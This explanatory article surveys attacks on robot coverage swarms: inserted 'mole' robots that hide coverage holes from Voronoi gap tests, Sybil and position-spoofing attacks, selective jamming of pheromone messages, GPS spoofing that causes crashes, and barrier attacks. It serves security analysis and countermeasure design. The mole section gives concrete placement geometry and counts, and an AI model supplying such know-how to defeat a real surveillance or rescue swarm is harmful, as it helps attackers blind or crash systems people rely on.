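# How robot swarms that cover an area can be subverted, and how to protect them

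## How a robot swarm covers an area and looks for gaps

A robot swarm is a group of many similar robots that act on local sensing and messages from nearby robots, with no central controller. Engineers propose swarms for jobs that require spreading over an area and watching it, such as surveillance, search and rescue, or monitoring oil leaks. Each robot applies the same few geometric rules, which are simple enough to check by hand, to the positions of the robots around it. These separate calculations determine the layout of the whole group. The robots treat a hostile robot's position the same way as a member's, so an adversary can exploit the rules that keep an area covered.

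The usual alternative to a swarm is a central planner, like those that each route hundreds of robots in a warehouse (*Facultative Swarming*, 2026). A planner with complete information finds better layouts, but the information can be hard to collect. *Distributed Multi-Coverage for Robot Swarms* (Guitouni and Becker, 2026) gives the example of drones inspecting a 1.2 km bridge, whose radios reach only about 100 m, and less near metal. In one of the paper's simulations, 20 robots were watching 270 points when 70 more appeared. The central solver took 82 seconds to recompute the layout, while under the swarm's local rules the robots near the new points adjusted and distant ones did not change. But the local rules used more total sensing area than the optimum, by an average of 46% on one set of benchmark problems and 69% on another.

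Sanghvi, Nagavalli and Sycara (2017), in *Exploiting Robotic Swarm Characteristics for Adversarial Subversion in Coverage Tasks*, list the properties of swarms that matter for security. Swarm robots are numerous and often cheap; a commercial quadrotor may cost tens or hundreds of dollars. They are homogeneous, so any robot can take another's place. They are also anonymous, which in practice means the swarm's rules use a robot's position but never its identity. As a result, the swarm keeps working when robots drop out or new ones arrive. The paper treats these properties as the swarm's weakness, because rules that accept any new robot will also accept a hostile one.

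A swarm that tolerates losses can still have gaps in its coverage. If only one robot watches a point and that robot fails, the point goes unwatched until the others detect the gap and move. A coverage swarm therefore needs a way to spread out and a way to find gaps.

### Two meanings of coverage

Sensing coverage means keeping every point of an area within the sensing radius r of at least one robot. Each point is either covered or not, and any uncovered part of the area is a coverage hole. Locational coverage means placing robots so that points of the area, weighted by importance, are close to the nearest robot. This closeness is a matter of degree, with no radius beyond which a point stops counting.

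The best way to score coverage depends on the robots' equipment. *Quantifying Robotic Swarm Coverage* (Anderson, Loeser and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes robots that either do their task at a point or do not from robots whose effectiveness fades with distance. The share of the area that no robot observes is the natural score for an all-or-nothing sensor, while an average over distances makes more sense for a sensor that fades.

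A layout that is good by one standard can be poor by the other. In *Feasibility Ceilings Before Learning*, Babarytskyi (2026) studied a team of interceptors waiting around the predicted arrival point of an incoming object, and counted a success only if the object came within distance r of an interceptor. Small teams placed by the locational standard reached barely half the coverage of closely packed teams, because penalizing squared distance moves some robots out toward unlikely arrival points.

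The same paper gives two constants that help in judging whether a swarm is large enough for sensing coverage. Equal discs that do not overlap can fill at most 90.69% of a plane, so full coverage requires overlap. The most efficient overlapping pattern uses discs whose combined area is about 1.21 times the area to be covered. With r = 30 m, that is roughly 430 robots per square kilometre, before any allowance for borders or losses, and a smaller swarm will have holes even if every robot works correctly.

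### Finding a gap from inside the swarm

A surveillance report can mislead if the network has gaps in its coverage. *Localized algorithms for coverage boundary detection in wireless sensor networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Fang, 2007) gives the military example of a network reporting that it has observed no enemy tanks when part of the field was out of range. Finding the gaps is trivial with a complete map of robot positions, but without one each robot has to check its own surroundings. The standard tool for this is the Voronoi cell.

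A robot's Voronoi cell consists of all points closer to that robot than to any other. The perpendicular bisector of the line between the robot and a neighbour cuts the plane in two, and the cell lies on the robot's side. Making this cut for every neighbour leaves the cell, a polygon with no dents. Together, the cells of all the robots fill the plane.

Suppose a point q in robot p's cell is more than r away from p. Every other robot is at least as far from q as p is, because otherwise q would belong to a different cell. So no robot is within r of q, and q lies in a coverage hole. Robot p can detect this hole without searching the rest of the swarm.

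This argument works only if all the robots have the same sensing radius. If a neighbour had a longer-range sensor, it might cover q from farther away, and p would report a hole that does not exist. But if every robot covers its whole cell, the swarm covers the whole area, whatever the radii.

To tell whether its Voronoi cell reaches beyond its sensing radius r, a robot only needs to check the cell's corners, because the farthest point of a bounded polygon is always a corner. If any corner is farther away than r, the robot is a boundary robot, which means it stands at the edge of a coverage hole. If every corner is within r, it is an interior robot.

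Suppose r = 30 m, and a robot's cell has one corner 28 m away and another 34 m away. The first corner is covered. The second is 4 m out of range, and one uncovered corner is enough to make the robot a boundary robot. Unless the second corner lies on the border of the area, the robot's bisectors with two neighbours meet there, so those neighbours are also exactly 34 m from it and no robot is nearer. All three robots will find the same corner out of range. A simple repair rule then moves a robot toward its farthest corner.

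A robot on the outer edge of the group has no neighbour on one side, so no bisector closes its cell there and the cell extends to infinity. No finite sensing radius can cover such a cell, so the robot can be classed as a boundary robot without further calculation. Zhang and colleagues prove that a cell is infinite exactly when all of the robot's neighbours fit within an angle of 180 degrees or less. A robot that can measure only bearings can still apply this check, though it will miss many robots around interior holes.

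Often the outer edge of the group is also the edge of the area, and nothing beyond it needs watching. If a robot knows where a straight border is, it can add a dummy neighbour at its own mirror image across the border. The border is then the bisector between the robot and the dummy, so it closes the cell and the corner test works as before.

A robot's true Voronoi cell can depend on robots far beyond radio range, especially where the swarm is sparse, which is where holes occur. The localized Voronoi method builds the cell only from neighbours within direct radio contact. Fewer neighbours cut into this localized cell, so it is at least as large as the true one. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the method, prove that using the localized cell causes no false alarms if the radio range is at least twice the sensing radius.

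If the localized cell contains a point beyond r, there is a coverage hole just outside the robot's sensing disc in that direction. No robot in radio contact is closer to that spot than the robot itself, so none of them covers it. Any robot out of contact is more than 2r from the robot, which is also too far away to cover the spot. The hole exists even if a distant robot covers the cell's far corner.

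For r = 30 m, then, the radios must reach 60 m. With a shorter radio range, no local method works for every arrangement of robots, because a robot out of contact may be covering the apparent gap. Sanghvi and colleagues nevertheless assume equal sensing and radio ranges in their model of a swarm that uses the localized test. A real swarm with such radios would raise false alarms. It could run the test with a smaller r, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, to get a conservative estimate of coverage. For real sensors, whose reach varies with direction, they also recommend using the shortest reach as r.

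The method needs only the distance and direction of neighbours in radio contact, and it rarely uses all of them. The robot starts with the nearest neighbour in each of four quadrants and builds a tentative cell. If every corner of the cell is covered, it stops, since more neighbours could only shrink the cell. Otherwise it adds the neighbours nearest to the uncovered corners and tries again. In a dense network, four to six neighbours are usually enough. This saves energy, but it also means that a robot's finding can depend on the positions of very few others.

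### Spreading out with Lloyd's algorithm

For locational coverage the swarm needs a number to reduce. Cortés, Martínez and colleagues (2002), in *Coverage control for mobile sensing networks*, use a cost that, for squared distance, takes this form:

H = ∫ minᵢ ‖q − pᵢ‖² φ(q) dq

Here pᵢ is the position of robot i, q runs over every point of the area, and φ(q) is the importance of q. The formula multiplies each point's squared distance to the nearest robot by the point's importance, then adds up the results over the area. Schwager (2009), in *A Gradient Optimization Approach to Adaptive Multi-Robot Control*, suggests using oil concentration as φ for robots cleaning up a spill, and the intensity of sound in the range of the human voice for robots listening for people.

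Lloyd's algorithm, which comes from the theory of signal quantization, lowers this cost by repeating a short cycle:

1. Each robot obtains the positions of its neighbours and builds its Voronoi cell.
2. It computes the centroid of the cell, that is, the average position of the cell's points weighted by importance.
3. It moves to the centroid, or at least toward it.
4. The robots exchange their new positions and begin again.

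No step can raise the cost. Rebuilding the cells assigns each point to its nearest robot, which is the lowest-cost assignment for those positions. Moving a robot closer to its cell's centroid reduces the cell's cost, which equals the cost with the robot at the centroid plus the cell's total importance times the robot's squared distance from the centroid. The robots stop moving when each is at the centroid of its own cell.

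The robots may settle into a layout that isn't the best one. If importance peaks in two separate places, too many robots can settle at one and too few at the other. Schwager notes that finding the best layout is hard even for a central computer. Cortés and colleagues point out that swapping two robots, along with their cells, doesn't change the value of the cost function.

Three robots on a line from 0 to 1, where every point is equally important, illustrate the process. Each robot's cell is a segment with its centroid at the midpoint, and neighbouring cells meet halfway between their robots. The robots start bunched up at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so their cells are 0 to 0.15, 0.15 to 0.25, and 0.25 to 1. Each robot then moves to the midpoint of its cell, which puts them at 0.075, 0.2 and 0.625. Further rounds go as follows.

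| Round | Left robot | Middle robot | Right robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.200 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.069 | 0.275 | 0.706 |
| 3 | 0.086 | 0.331 | 0.745 |
| 10 | 0.155 | 0.477 | 0.822 |
| At rest | 1/6 | 1/2 | 5/6 |

At rest, each robot sits at the midpoint of its cell. For the left robot, x₁ must be half of (x₁ + x₂)/2, so x₂ = 3x₁. For the middle robot, x₂ must be halfway between x₁ and x₃, so x₃ = 5x₁. For the right robot, 3x₃ = x₂ + 2, and substituting gives x₁ = 1/6. The cells are then equal thirds of the line, and the cost has fallen from about 0.115 to 0.009.

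If one robot is removed, the remaining two move to 1/4 and 3/4. If a fourth is added instead, the four settle at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. The robots don't have to announce the change, because the next round of cells reflects it. The line also shows the difference between the two kinds of coverage. If each robot senses only 0.1 in either direction, the three robots leave 40% of the line unobserved once they settle, and Lloyd's algorithm doesn't move them any further.

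The algorithm is still commonly used. Guitouni and Becker use it to spread out their robots before assigning them points to watch, and *Distributed Time-Varying Coverage Control via Singular Perturbations* (2025) describes it as a well-established approach for importance maps that do not change over time. If the map does change, the natural extension of the algorithm requires every robot to communicate with every other.

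Even in the fixed version, a robot does not know in advance how far away its farthest Voronoi neighbour is, so, as Schwager observes, no radio range shorter than the width of the area is certain to be enough. In practice robots work with the neighbours they can reach, and his experiments and simulations suggest that performance declines gradually as the range shrinks. *HMPCC* (2025) uses cells that stop at half the range within which robots detect one another, the same factor of two as in the gap test. A point within half the range of one robot can be closer to another only if the two robots are within the full range of each other.

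### What both methods take on trust

The gap test and Lloyd's algorithm both take a set of neighbour positions as input, and neither checks where the positions came from. Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel (2025) remark in *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* that most work on swarms assumes all robots are functional and cooperative.

Both methods assume that every neighbour is a member of the swarm. Any position in the list produces a bisector, which can shrink the cell. In the example with r = 30 m, one more robot in the right place could remove the corner at 34 m and turn a boundary robot into an interior one. This is correct if the new robot is an honest member, because it watches the ground on its side of the bisector and runs the gap test on its own cell. A robot that passes the test has checked only its own cell and relies on its neighbours to check the ground beyond it. Moles,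 which are hostile robots inserted among the members to hide coverage holes, take over that ground without reporting its gaps. Zhang and colleagues mention "trusted neighbors" when they count the steps of their computation, but the test does not check whether neighbours can be trusted.

The swarm also relies on robots reporting their positions accurately. In the version of Lloyd's algorithm that Cortés and colleagues give for communicating robots, a robot sends out a request and its neighbours reply with their locations. In the swarm that Wenger and colleagues study, every robot broadcasts its position at the start of each round. Even an accidental navigation error of a few metres can move a corner from 31 m to 29 m and change the result of the gap test. Robots that measure their neighbours' positions directly don't have to rely on these messages, but the measurements don't show who each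 neighbour belongs to.

Both methods assume that a robot's neighbours follow the same rule. The proof that Lloyd's algorithm converges requires that no robot ever moves farther from the centroid of its cell. If one robot does, convergence is no longer guaranteed, but the other robots still compute their cells around it and move to the new centroids. An antagonist, a hostile robot that tries to take control of a chosen region, can therefore do so just by moving there, because the honest robots will adjust their positions to make room for it.

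## What an attacker can exploit and what it may want

A security assessment of a swarm begins by specifying what the attacker can do, what it knows and what it wants, because a defence that stops one attacker may not stop another. Cryptographic keys, for example, can stop an outsider from sending messages as if it were a member of the swarm, but they can't stop it from flying a drone at the robots to make them swerve.

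Higgins, Tomlinson and Martin believed their paper *Security Challenges for Swarm Robotics* (2008) was the first attempt to list the security problems of robot swarms. They published the work again as *Survey on Security Challenges for Swarm Robotics* (2009), which researchers still cite. They wanted designers to deal with security before swarms came into wide use, and pointed to mobile phones as a warning. First-generation phones broadcast their identities unencrypted and were easy to clone, and the industry later had to modify the technology at great expense.

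### Useful properties and the weaknesses they bring

A swarm of anonymous robots needs no register of members, but its robots cannot check whether a neighbour belongs to the swarm. Higgins and colleagues point out that authentication requires some notion of identity, and that some swarm designs deliberately avoid giving robots individual identities. All the robots could share one secret instead, but anyone who captured a single robot might extract it.

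Because the robots are interchangeable, an attacker who takes one apart learns how all the others behave. Sargeant's 2019 thesis, *The Detection Of Malicious Activities Within A Robotic Swarm*, describes attackers who capture a robot, work out its program and build a hostile swarm to match.

An open swarm, which robots may join or leave during operation, can replace lost robots and grow with its task. But each robot senses only its own surroundings, so the swarm may not detect extra members. If it does, Sargeant adds, it may be unable to tell reinforcements from intruders.

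Robots that rely on their neighbours can manage with short-range sensors and radios. This reliance also lets a hostile robot affect robots that cannot sense it, because its neighbours react to it and their neighbours react to them. The terrain can make this worse. In one of Sargeant's examples, a river divides the area and messages can cross only at a bridge. A single hostile robot on the bridge can alter or drop every message between the two halves. On open ground, the honest robots would relay the messages around it.

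Mutual avoidance prevents collisions, but a hostile robot can use it to make members move. If it comes closer than the minimum distance that members keep from one another, they will back away. Keys offer little protection, because a robot must avoid a solid object whether or not the object belongs to the swarm. *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues, 2025) combined outdoor flights of ten drones with simulations. Faced with an intruder, the flock turned rapidly, spread out briefly and was well aligned again within seconds. The paper presents this responsiveness as an advantage, but an attacker might provoke the same turns on purpose.

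Some swarms coordinate through marks left in the environment, as ants do with scent trails. Biologists call this stigmergy. The robots then don't have to meet or stay in radio contact, but an attacker can add false marks or remove real ones. It is also hard for a robot to tell why a mark is missing. Sargeant imagines a robot following a scent trail that suddenly stops. An attacker may have erased the trail, or rain may have washed it away.

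### What the attacker can do

In *Securing emergent behaviour in swarm robotics*, Chen and Ng (2021) classify attackers in three ways. An insider has the swarm's keys and an outsider does not. A passive attacker only listens or watches, while an active one sends messages or takes part in the swarm. A local attacker sees and affects only the robots around it, while a global one sees the whole swarm and can coordinate disturbances in several places. Chen and Ng expect keys to stop most outsiders, but they find an active insider much harder to deal with because its messages are valid and its bad behaviour can look like ordinary swarm behaviour.

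The distinction between insider and outsider is less clear when robots only observe each other. Chen and Ng assume that an outsider would look different or fail authentication. Neither the gap test nor Lloyd's algorithm checks for either, so a robot without keys can still change the members' cells.

For a coverage swarm, the attacker's powers run roughly from the least access to the most:

| Power | What the attacker needs | What it gains |
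|---|---|---|
| Moving near the swarm | A vehicle that the robots can sense | Robots that swerve or retreat |
| Inserting a robot that follows the message format | Knowledge of the format, and a key if the swarm uses keys | A position that neighbours use in computing their cells |
| Lying about position | A robot whose reports the others believe | Influence in places where it has no robot |
| Inventing identities | A transmitter, and identities that pass as genuine | The influence of many robots for the price of one |
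| Taking over a member | Capture, hacking or access to the supply chain | The other powers, with valid keys |

Attack drones outside the swarm use the first power, and moles use the second. In a Sybil attack, one attacker invents identities to pose as many participants. An attacker could also capture a robot, tamper with it and put it back to influence the group, a threat that Higgins and colleagues consider unique to swarms. Sargeant adds that hostile robots could enter through the supply chain before the swarm is released, then behave normally until a command, a place or a time triggers them. A captured robot that has been tampered with is one kind of Byzantine robot, a term for any member that departs from its specification, through a fault or by intent.

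The order is only rough, because an outsider can sometimes produce the effects of a stronger attacker. For example, an outsider can send false satellite navigation signals that make an honest swarm member report the wrong position.

What an attacker knows about a swarm matters as much as its access to it. An attacker can learn in detail how a swarm works from a captured robot, or learn part of this by watching how the members react. Sanghvi and colleagues' method for placing moles requires the position of every member, the sensing radius and the body radius. An observer who can see the whole area could estimate the positions, but would probably have to learn the sensing radius some other way.

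The same attacker may also change its methods. Sargeant describes one that commits few resources while a swarm is far away and many more as the swarm approaches something the attacker wants to protect. The attacker may start with a stealthy attack and switch to an open one if that fails.

### What the attacker may want

An attacker's aims differ in how much secrecy they require. Hiding a gap works only while the owner believes the coverage report. An attacker that wants to hold a region can tolerate some attention, since the honest robots will move aside anyway and their new positions may look like normal adjustment. Denying service altogether, for instance by jamming every radio link, is hard to hide.

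Slowing the task is harder to notice, because searches vary in length even without an attacker. Sargeant simulated attacks on two swarms and found that an attacker could manipulate both. In the first swarm, robots guide each other to a target by sharing their estimated distance to it and the age of that information. A hostile robot can report a random distance and make it look recent, so searchers trust it over honest reports. The second swarm looks for landmines, and Sargeant attacked it with false mines and false scent.

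An attacker may also want the swarm's work for itself. In another of Sargeant's examples, a mining company sends out a swarm to survey for minerals, and a rival diverts it to survey a different place.

Finally, an attacker may want to cause crashes. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) describes a testing program that looks for false position signals that would make a drone swarm crash. Under one control algorithm, which prioritizes keeping formation over avoiding collisions, the program gave false signals to one drone, and a second drone hit an obstacle while adjusting to the change in formation. An investigator who examined only the second drone would miss the one that received the false signals. Under another algorithm, which prioritizes avoiding collisions, drones crashed into each other.

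Sargeant divides the ways to pursue these aims into four types: changing a robot's goal, changing its behaviour, altering the terrain and interfering with communication through the environment. In *Swarm attack*, Primiero, Tuci and colleagues (2018) divide them in much the same way and remark that experimental studies are "still sparse".

### Damage per blocked message

One of the earlier experiments concerned a swarm that uses digital pheromones to cover an area. These are numbers that robots assign to squares on a map and share by radio, in imitation of insects' scent marks. Each robot puts a repulsive mark on the square it has just left, which steers the others away. Attractive marks draw robots to places that need more visits. A robot adds up the effects of the marks on each adjacent square and chooses its next square at random, with better odds for squares with higher totals.

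*Stealthy Attacks on Pheromone Swarming* (Kelly, Richter and Guirguis, 2013) studies an attacker that blocks some of the messages. A robot that misses the message about a repulsive mark doesn't know that another robot has just visited that square, and may go there too. In the paper's simulations, a mark started at strength 44 and lost 4 at each step, so it disappeared after 11 steps and the square was open to visits again.

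The simplest attack blocks every message. A proximity attack blocks a robot's outgoing messages only when another robot is within a set distance, which is when a collision is most likely. A threshold attack blocks a message only if the loss would make the robots' maps wrong by more than a set amount. Kelly and colleagues compare the attacks by their potency:

potency = damage / cost

Damage can be measured by the number of collisions, the errors in the robots' maps, or the steps the swarm fails to complete. The attacker's risk of discovery is measured by the number of messages it blocks, because each one adds to that risk.

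Kelly and colleagues then tried the attacks on iRobot Create machines, small wheeled robots that carried netbook computers around a 4-by-6 grid. Without an attack, the robots covered the grid in 32 steps on average and had no collisions in 100 steps. When the attacker blocked every message, the first collision came after 23 steps and 46 blocked messages, on average over eight runs. The threshold attack caused a collision after 22 steps and 14 blocked messages, and the proximity attack caused one after 14 steps and only 3 blocked messages.

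The paper reports an advantage for the selective attacks of up to 14 times in simulation and 7.5 times on the physical robots. Its averages suggest a smaller advantage in simulation and a larger one on the robots, so the ranking of the attacks is more reliable than the exact multiples. The ranking also depends on the task. When the researchers added a target to the grid, the proximity attack became 78% less potent and the threshold attack 81% more potent, though both were still more potent than blocking everything.

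In simulation, the attacks also made robots visit the target more often than usual, because the robots still knew about its attractive mark but missed the repulsive marks that others had left around it. The robots were repeating each other's work, but an owner who checked only that important places were getting visits would not notice.

These experiments assumed an attacker that knew every robot's position and map and could block any message it chose. A server simulated the jamming by withholding messages, so the results don't show how hard such precise jamming would be in the field. Collision avoidance would prevent many of the crashes, but not the repeated work.

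### Threats in the terrain

The term "adversarial coverage" has a different meaning in part of the robotics literature. *Adversarial Modeling in the Robotic Coverage Problem* (Yehoshua and Agmon, 2015) uses "coverage" to mean that a robot visits every part of an area, and the adversary is a set of threats at fixed places that may stop it. The paper analyzes the problem from the viewpoint of a defender with k stationary guards. Each guard stops the robot with probability p whenever the robot enters its position, so the robot survives n such entries with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.3, a guard has a 30% chance of stopping a robot that enters its position once and a 51% chance of stopping one that enters it twice.

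The defender therefore wants guards where the robot passes most often. If it knows the robot's path, it can count the visits to each place. If not, Yehoshua and Agmon suggest looking for places that any path must revisit. For example, a robot that has to search two rooms and return to its starting point must go through the only door between them at least twice.

This problem exists even for a single robot, which has no neighbours for an attacker to deceive or push aside. A safer route might solve it, but would not help a swarm that has moles among its members. Agmon's *Robotic Strategic Behavior in Adversarial Environments* makes a distinction that does apply to swarms, between fixed threats and strategic adversaries, which respond to what the robots do. An attacker that watches a swarm before placing its moles is strategic, so a test with hostile robots in random places would understate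 the danger.

### Who gains from deceiving a swarm

Sanghvi and colleagues write from the attacker's side and want to stop a hostile swarm from finding the gaps in its surveillance. They cite a 2014 report by Paul Scharre, published by the think tank Center for a New American Security, which says that swarm robots may be so cheap that the ammunition needed to destroy them costs more than the swarm. Inserting a few robots into the swarm could then be a better strategy than destroying it, and the enemy would still believe its swarm was working.

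However, the paper does not estimate what the moles would cost. The moles have to communicate like swarm members and stay close to them, and the attacker must track the whole swarm. Whether deception is cheaper than ammunition depends on how many moles the gaps require and how long they have to remain. Sanghvi and colleagues add that owners of friendly swarms need the same research to develop countermeasures.

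Owners of civil swarms have their own reasons to want protection. Higgins and colleagues argue that the data used by robots cleaning up an oil spill may not be secret but must be correct and available. A robot from another swarm with a different goal could disrupt such a swarm by accident if the two met. In disaster relief, several swarms may work in the same place, so each would need to recognize its own members. Commercial swarms would also attract people who want to steal data or services.

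### The record of real incidents

There is no known case, in the 2026 news or the research literature discussed here, of anyone subverting a deployed swarm through its collective rules. The closest incidents involve interference or hacking. In May 2026, almost 90 of about a thousand drones fell into the water during a light show at the Vivid Sydney festival, injuring nobody. Mejias and Roberts (2026), in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work*, report that the failure "has been blamed on radio interference".

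In December 2011, Iranian forces captured an American RQ-170 drone. Kelly and colleagues mention the claim that the captors jammed its signals and then gave it a false location, but the drone was not part of a swarm. *Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station* (Laskov, 2026) describes a talk by the security researcher Nick Aleks on infecting one drone and using it to compromise others. That attack exploits the trust between drones, as a mole does, but it uses flaws in a communication protocol rather than the rules that position the robots.

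The lack of known attacks is weak evidence that deployed swarms are safe. Sargeant observed in 2019 that most proposed uses of swarms were still theoretical, so attackers have had few targets. Military owners may also have reason to keep an attack quiet, and other attacks might go unreported because the swarm didn't detect the gap in its coverage.

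## How inserted robots hide gaps in coverage

The mole attack leaves a coverage hole open and keeps the swarm from detecting it. The inserted robots, called moles, take over parts of the Voronoi cells of the swarm's original members, called citizens, until every citizen's cell fits within its sensing radius. Every citizen then passes the gap test, so none reports the hole or moves to close it. The moles don't need to jam radios, break encryption or report false positions.

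### The attacker's problem

Sanghvi and colleagues describe an attacker that watches a surveillance swarm and looks for holes that open up as it moves. The attacker knows where every citizen is at a given moment, and it wants the smallest number of moles that meets three conditions:

1. No citizen is a boundary robot once the moles count as neighbours.
2. The centres of any two robots are at least 2 r_min apart, so that no bodies overlap.
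3. The radio network of citizens and moles together is connected.

With P for the set of citizens and Q for the set of moles, the paper writes this as

minimize |Q| subject to B_Q(P) = ∅, ‖u − v‖ ≥ 2 r_min for all u, v in P ∪ Q, and λ₂ > 0

B_Q(P) is the set of citizens that fail the gap test when the moles are present. λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian, a matrix that records which robots are in range of each other. It is positive exactly when the network is connected. If the citizens start out connected, the attacker can keep the network connected without calculating λ₂ by placing each new mole within r of some robot already in place.

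The first condition applies only to citizens, so a mole may stand at the edge of a hole of any size. If the condition applied to moles too, the attacker would have to fill every hole with robots and would end up covering the area for the swarm.

Extra neighbours can only shrink a cell, so a citizen that passes the test still passes after the attacker adds more moles elsewhere. The attacker can therefore place moles for one citizen at a time. This holds only while the existing robots stay in place. If a citizen moves or a mole leaves, the cells change and the hole may become detectable again.

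### A hole with a silent edge

Suppose 24 citizens stand evenly spaced on a circle with a radius of 100 m. Each has a sensing radius of 30 m, a body radius of 10 m and a radio that reaches 60 m. Other robots cover the ground outside the circle. This leaves a hole about 140 m across inside the circle. Each citizen's cell is a wedge that reaches the centre, 100 m away, so all 24 are boundary robots.

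The attacker now puts a mole 30 m inward from every third citizen. These eight moles cut off the wedges, so the farthest inner corner of any citizen's cell is now 28.4 m from that citizen, and all 24 citizens pass the test. But the moles' own cells extend 70 m to the centre, and a hole at least 80 m across still lies beyond the sensing radius of every robot, including the moles.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if any point of the area is uncovered, at least one robot has a cell that it can't fully cover. This is still true after the attack, but the robots with such cells have changed. Before the attack, they were 24 honest robots. Afterwards they are only the eight moles, which don't report the gap. The swarm relies on the robots next to a hole to report it, and an attacker can choose which robots those are.

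A different local test would have the same weakness. In *The Coverage Problem in a Wireless Sensor Network*, Huang and Tseng (2005) have each sensor check whether other sensors cover the rim of its sensing disc. They prove that the sensors cover the whole area if and only if every sensor passes. In the example, all the citizens would also pass this test, because the moles' discs cover every part of the citizens' rims that faces the hole.

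Moles' silence is harder to notice when most robots normally report nothing. *A Coverage Inference Protocol for Wireless Sensor Networks*, by Zhang, Zhang and Fang, describes a reporting system based on the gap test. Only boundary robots send their positions to the base station, which reconstructs the covered area from them. This saves energy, since most robots in a dense network have nothing to report. But if the robots around a hole are moles and stay silent, the base station receives the same information as it would if there were no hole.

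The paper compares this with a simpler scheme in which every robot regularly reports to the base station. That scheme uses much more energy in a dense network, but it would also give the owner the moles' positions. The owner could then find the hole in the middle of the example by computing the moles' cells.

The owner would still overlook much of the unwatched ground. About 37% of the original hole is out of range of every robot. The other 63% is within 30 m of a mole but out of range of every citizen. A map of sensing discs would show that 63% as covered, although the moles need not report what they observe there, or even carry a sensor.

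### How much of a gap one mole can close

To plan the attack, Sanghvi and colleagues measure each citizen's exposure as an angle. Each part of a boundary robot's cell that lies beyond the robot's sensing radius is a protrusion, and the angle it spans as seen from the robot is the protrusion angle. A citizen can have several protrusions, separated by directions in which neighbours limit its cell.

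A mole at distance d from a citizen creates a bisector halfway between them, at distance d/2. Consider a straight line that leaves the citizen at an angle φ to the direction of the mole. It reaches the bisector after a distance of (d/2)/cos φ. The citizen's cell ends there, and the end is within sensing radius if cos φ is at least d/2r. The mole therefore closes every direction up to arccos(d/2r) on either side of itself, or in total

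2 arccos(d / 2r)

The angle grows as the mole comes closer. The bodies must not overlap, so the smallest possible distance is 2 r_min. This gives the paper's lemma that one mole can close a protrusion angle if and only if it is at most 2 arccos(r_min / r). With r = 30 m, the limits are as follows.

| Body radius r_min | Closest distance of a mole | Largest angle it can close |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 30 m | 120° |
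| 10 m | 20 m | 141° |
| 3 m | 6 m | 169° |
| 1 m | 2 m | 176° |

Smaller robots are easier to deceive because a mole can get closer to them. The gap a mole can close is always less than 180 degrees, since reaching 180 would require robots of zero size. Even at the largest distance, r, a mole still closes a gap of 120 degrees.

Other robots never block the closest spot in an exposed direction. If a robot stood less than 2 r_min from that spot, it would be less than r from the point where the exposed direction leaves the citizen's sensing disc. It would then cover that point, and the direction would not be exposed.

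The attacker often has a choice of positions for the mole. With r_min = 10 m, a mole straight ahead of the citizen can close a 60-degree angle from anywhere between 20 and 52 m away, provided that the citizen's radio reaches it. More generally, the attacker picks a line that cuts the protrusion off from the citizen and places the mole at the citizen's mirror image across that line. Designers use the same construction when they add a dummy neighbour to mark the border of the area, but the attacker uses it to create a false border.

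Under Sanghvi and colleagues' stricter formal definition, a mole closes a protrusion angle only if moles' sensing discs cover every point of the protrusion. Their proof shows only that the mole cuts back the citizen's cell, which is enough for the attack to work. A robot at the outer edge of a swarm has a protrusion that extends to infinity, which no number of discs could cover.

### Why a lone citizen takes three moles

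A citizen with no neighbours has the whole plane as its cell, and its protrusion angle is 360 degrees. One mole always closes less than 180 degrees, so two can't close the full angle. With r_min = 10 m, two moles close at most 282 degrees and leave 78 degrees open. Even with r_min = 1 m, about 8 degrees stay open.

Three moles can always close the full circle if r_min is at most r/2, because each can then close at least 120 degrees. Sanghvi and colleagues assume this limit because otherwise two robots could not come within range of each other without colliding.

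For r = 30 m and r_min = 10 m, the attacker can place the moles 20 m from the citizen, 120 degrees apart. The three bisectors then form a triangle around the citizen. Its sides are 10 m from the citizen and its corners are 20 m away. Everything in the triangle is within 30 m of the citizen, so the citizen passes the test and counts as an interior robot, even though the swarm has only four robots to cover an infinite plane.

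The citizen still observes as much ground as before, a sensing disc of about 2,830 m². But the moles have reduced the area it checks for gaps to the 520 m² triangle, which is 18% of the area it can see.

By the paper's second theorem, two moles are enough to close any protrusion angle in a connected swarm with more than one citizen. Every citizen has at least one other citizen within r, which already closes at least 120 degrees. The protrusion angle therefore can't exceed 240 degrees, which two moles can close by covering 120 degrees each.

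The first mole has to stand to one side of a 240-degree gap. If both robots have the largest permitted bodies and the mole stands in the middle, it leaves 60 degrees open on each side, and a second mole can't close both openings. If the first mole instead closes the 120 degrees next to the existing neighbour, the second can close the rest.

The theorem limits the number of moles per protrusion angle, and a citizen with several narrow angles may need a separate mole for each. Sanghvi and colleagues extend the argument for a lone citizen to set a limit of three moles per citizen. That argument doesn't account for other robots, which may already occupy a spot from which one mole could close two angles.

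### The same geometry as a barrier

*On the Vulnerabilities of Voronoi-Based Approaches to Mobile Sensor Deployment* (Bartolini, Ciavarella and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack closely related to that of Sanghvi and colleagues, who a year later believed they were the first to study how to keep a swarm from discovering holes. In the 2016 attack, the sensors are still spreading out over an area by moving toward the uncovered corners of their cells. The attacker places a line of captured sensors across their path and has them stand still while broadcasting their true positions.

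The honest sensors stop near the line. Their cells end at the bisectors with the barrier, and every corner on that side is within range, so the rule doesn't move them any farther. The paper proves that the barrier works with gaps of up to √3 r between hostile sensors. With r = 30 m, that is 52 m, and no honest sensor that starts more than 15 m from the line will cross it. A straight barrier one kilometre long would take about 20 hostile sensors.

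The number of robots needed for the barrier depends on the perimeter of the region the attacker wants to keep empty. Adding honest sensors doesn't help, since they stop at the barrier too. However, the barrier must be in place before the honest sensors get past it, and it has no effect on an area they already cover completely. Moles can join even after a swarm has finished spreading out, and can hide any holes that remain or appear later.

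### Which assumptions the attack needs

The mole attack is based on a simplified model of a swarm. Most of the simplifications affect only how many moles the attacker needs or how carefully it must place them, so the attack would still work if they were false.

In *Autonomous Deployment of Heterogeneous Mobile Sensors*, Bartolini, Calamoneri and colleagues say that assuming identical devices, and therefore equal sensing radii, is unrealistic in most practical settings. They replace Voronoi cells with Laguerre cells, which take each sensor's range into account, so a longer-range sensor is responsible for more ground.

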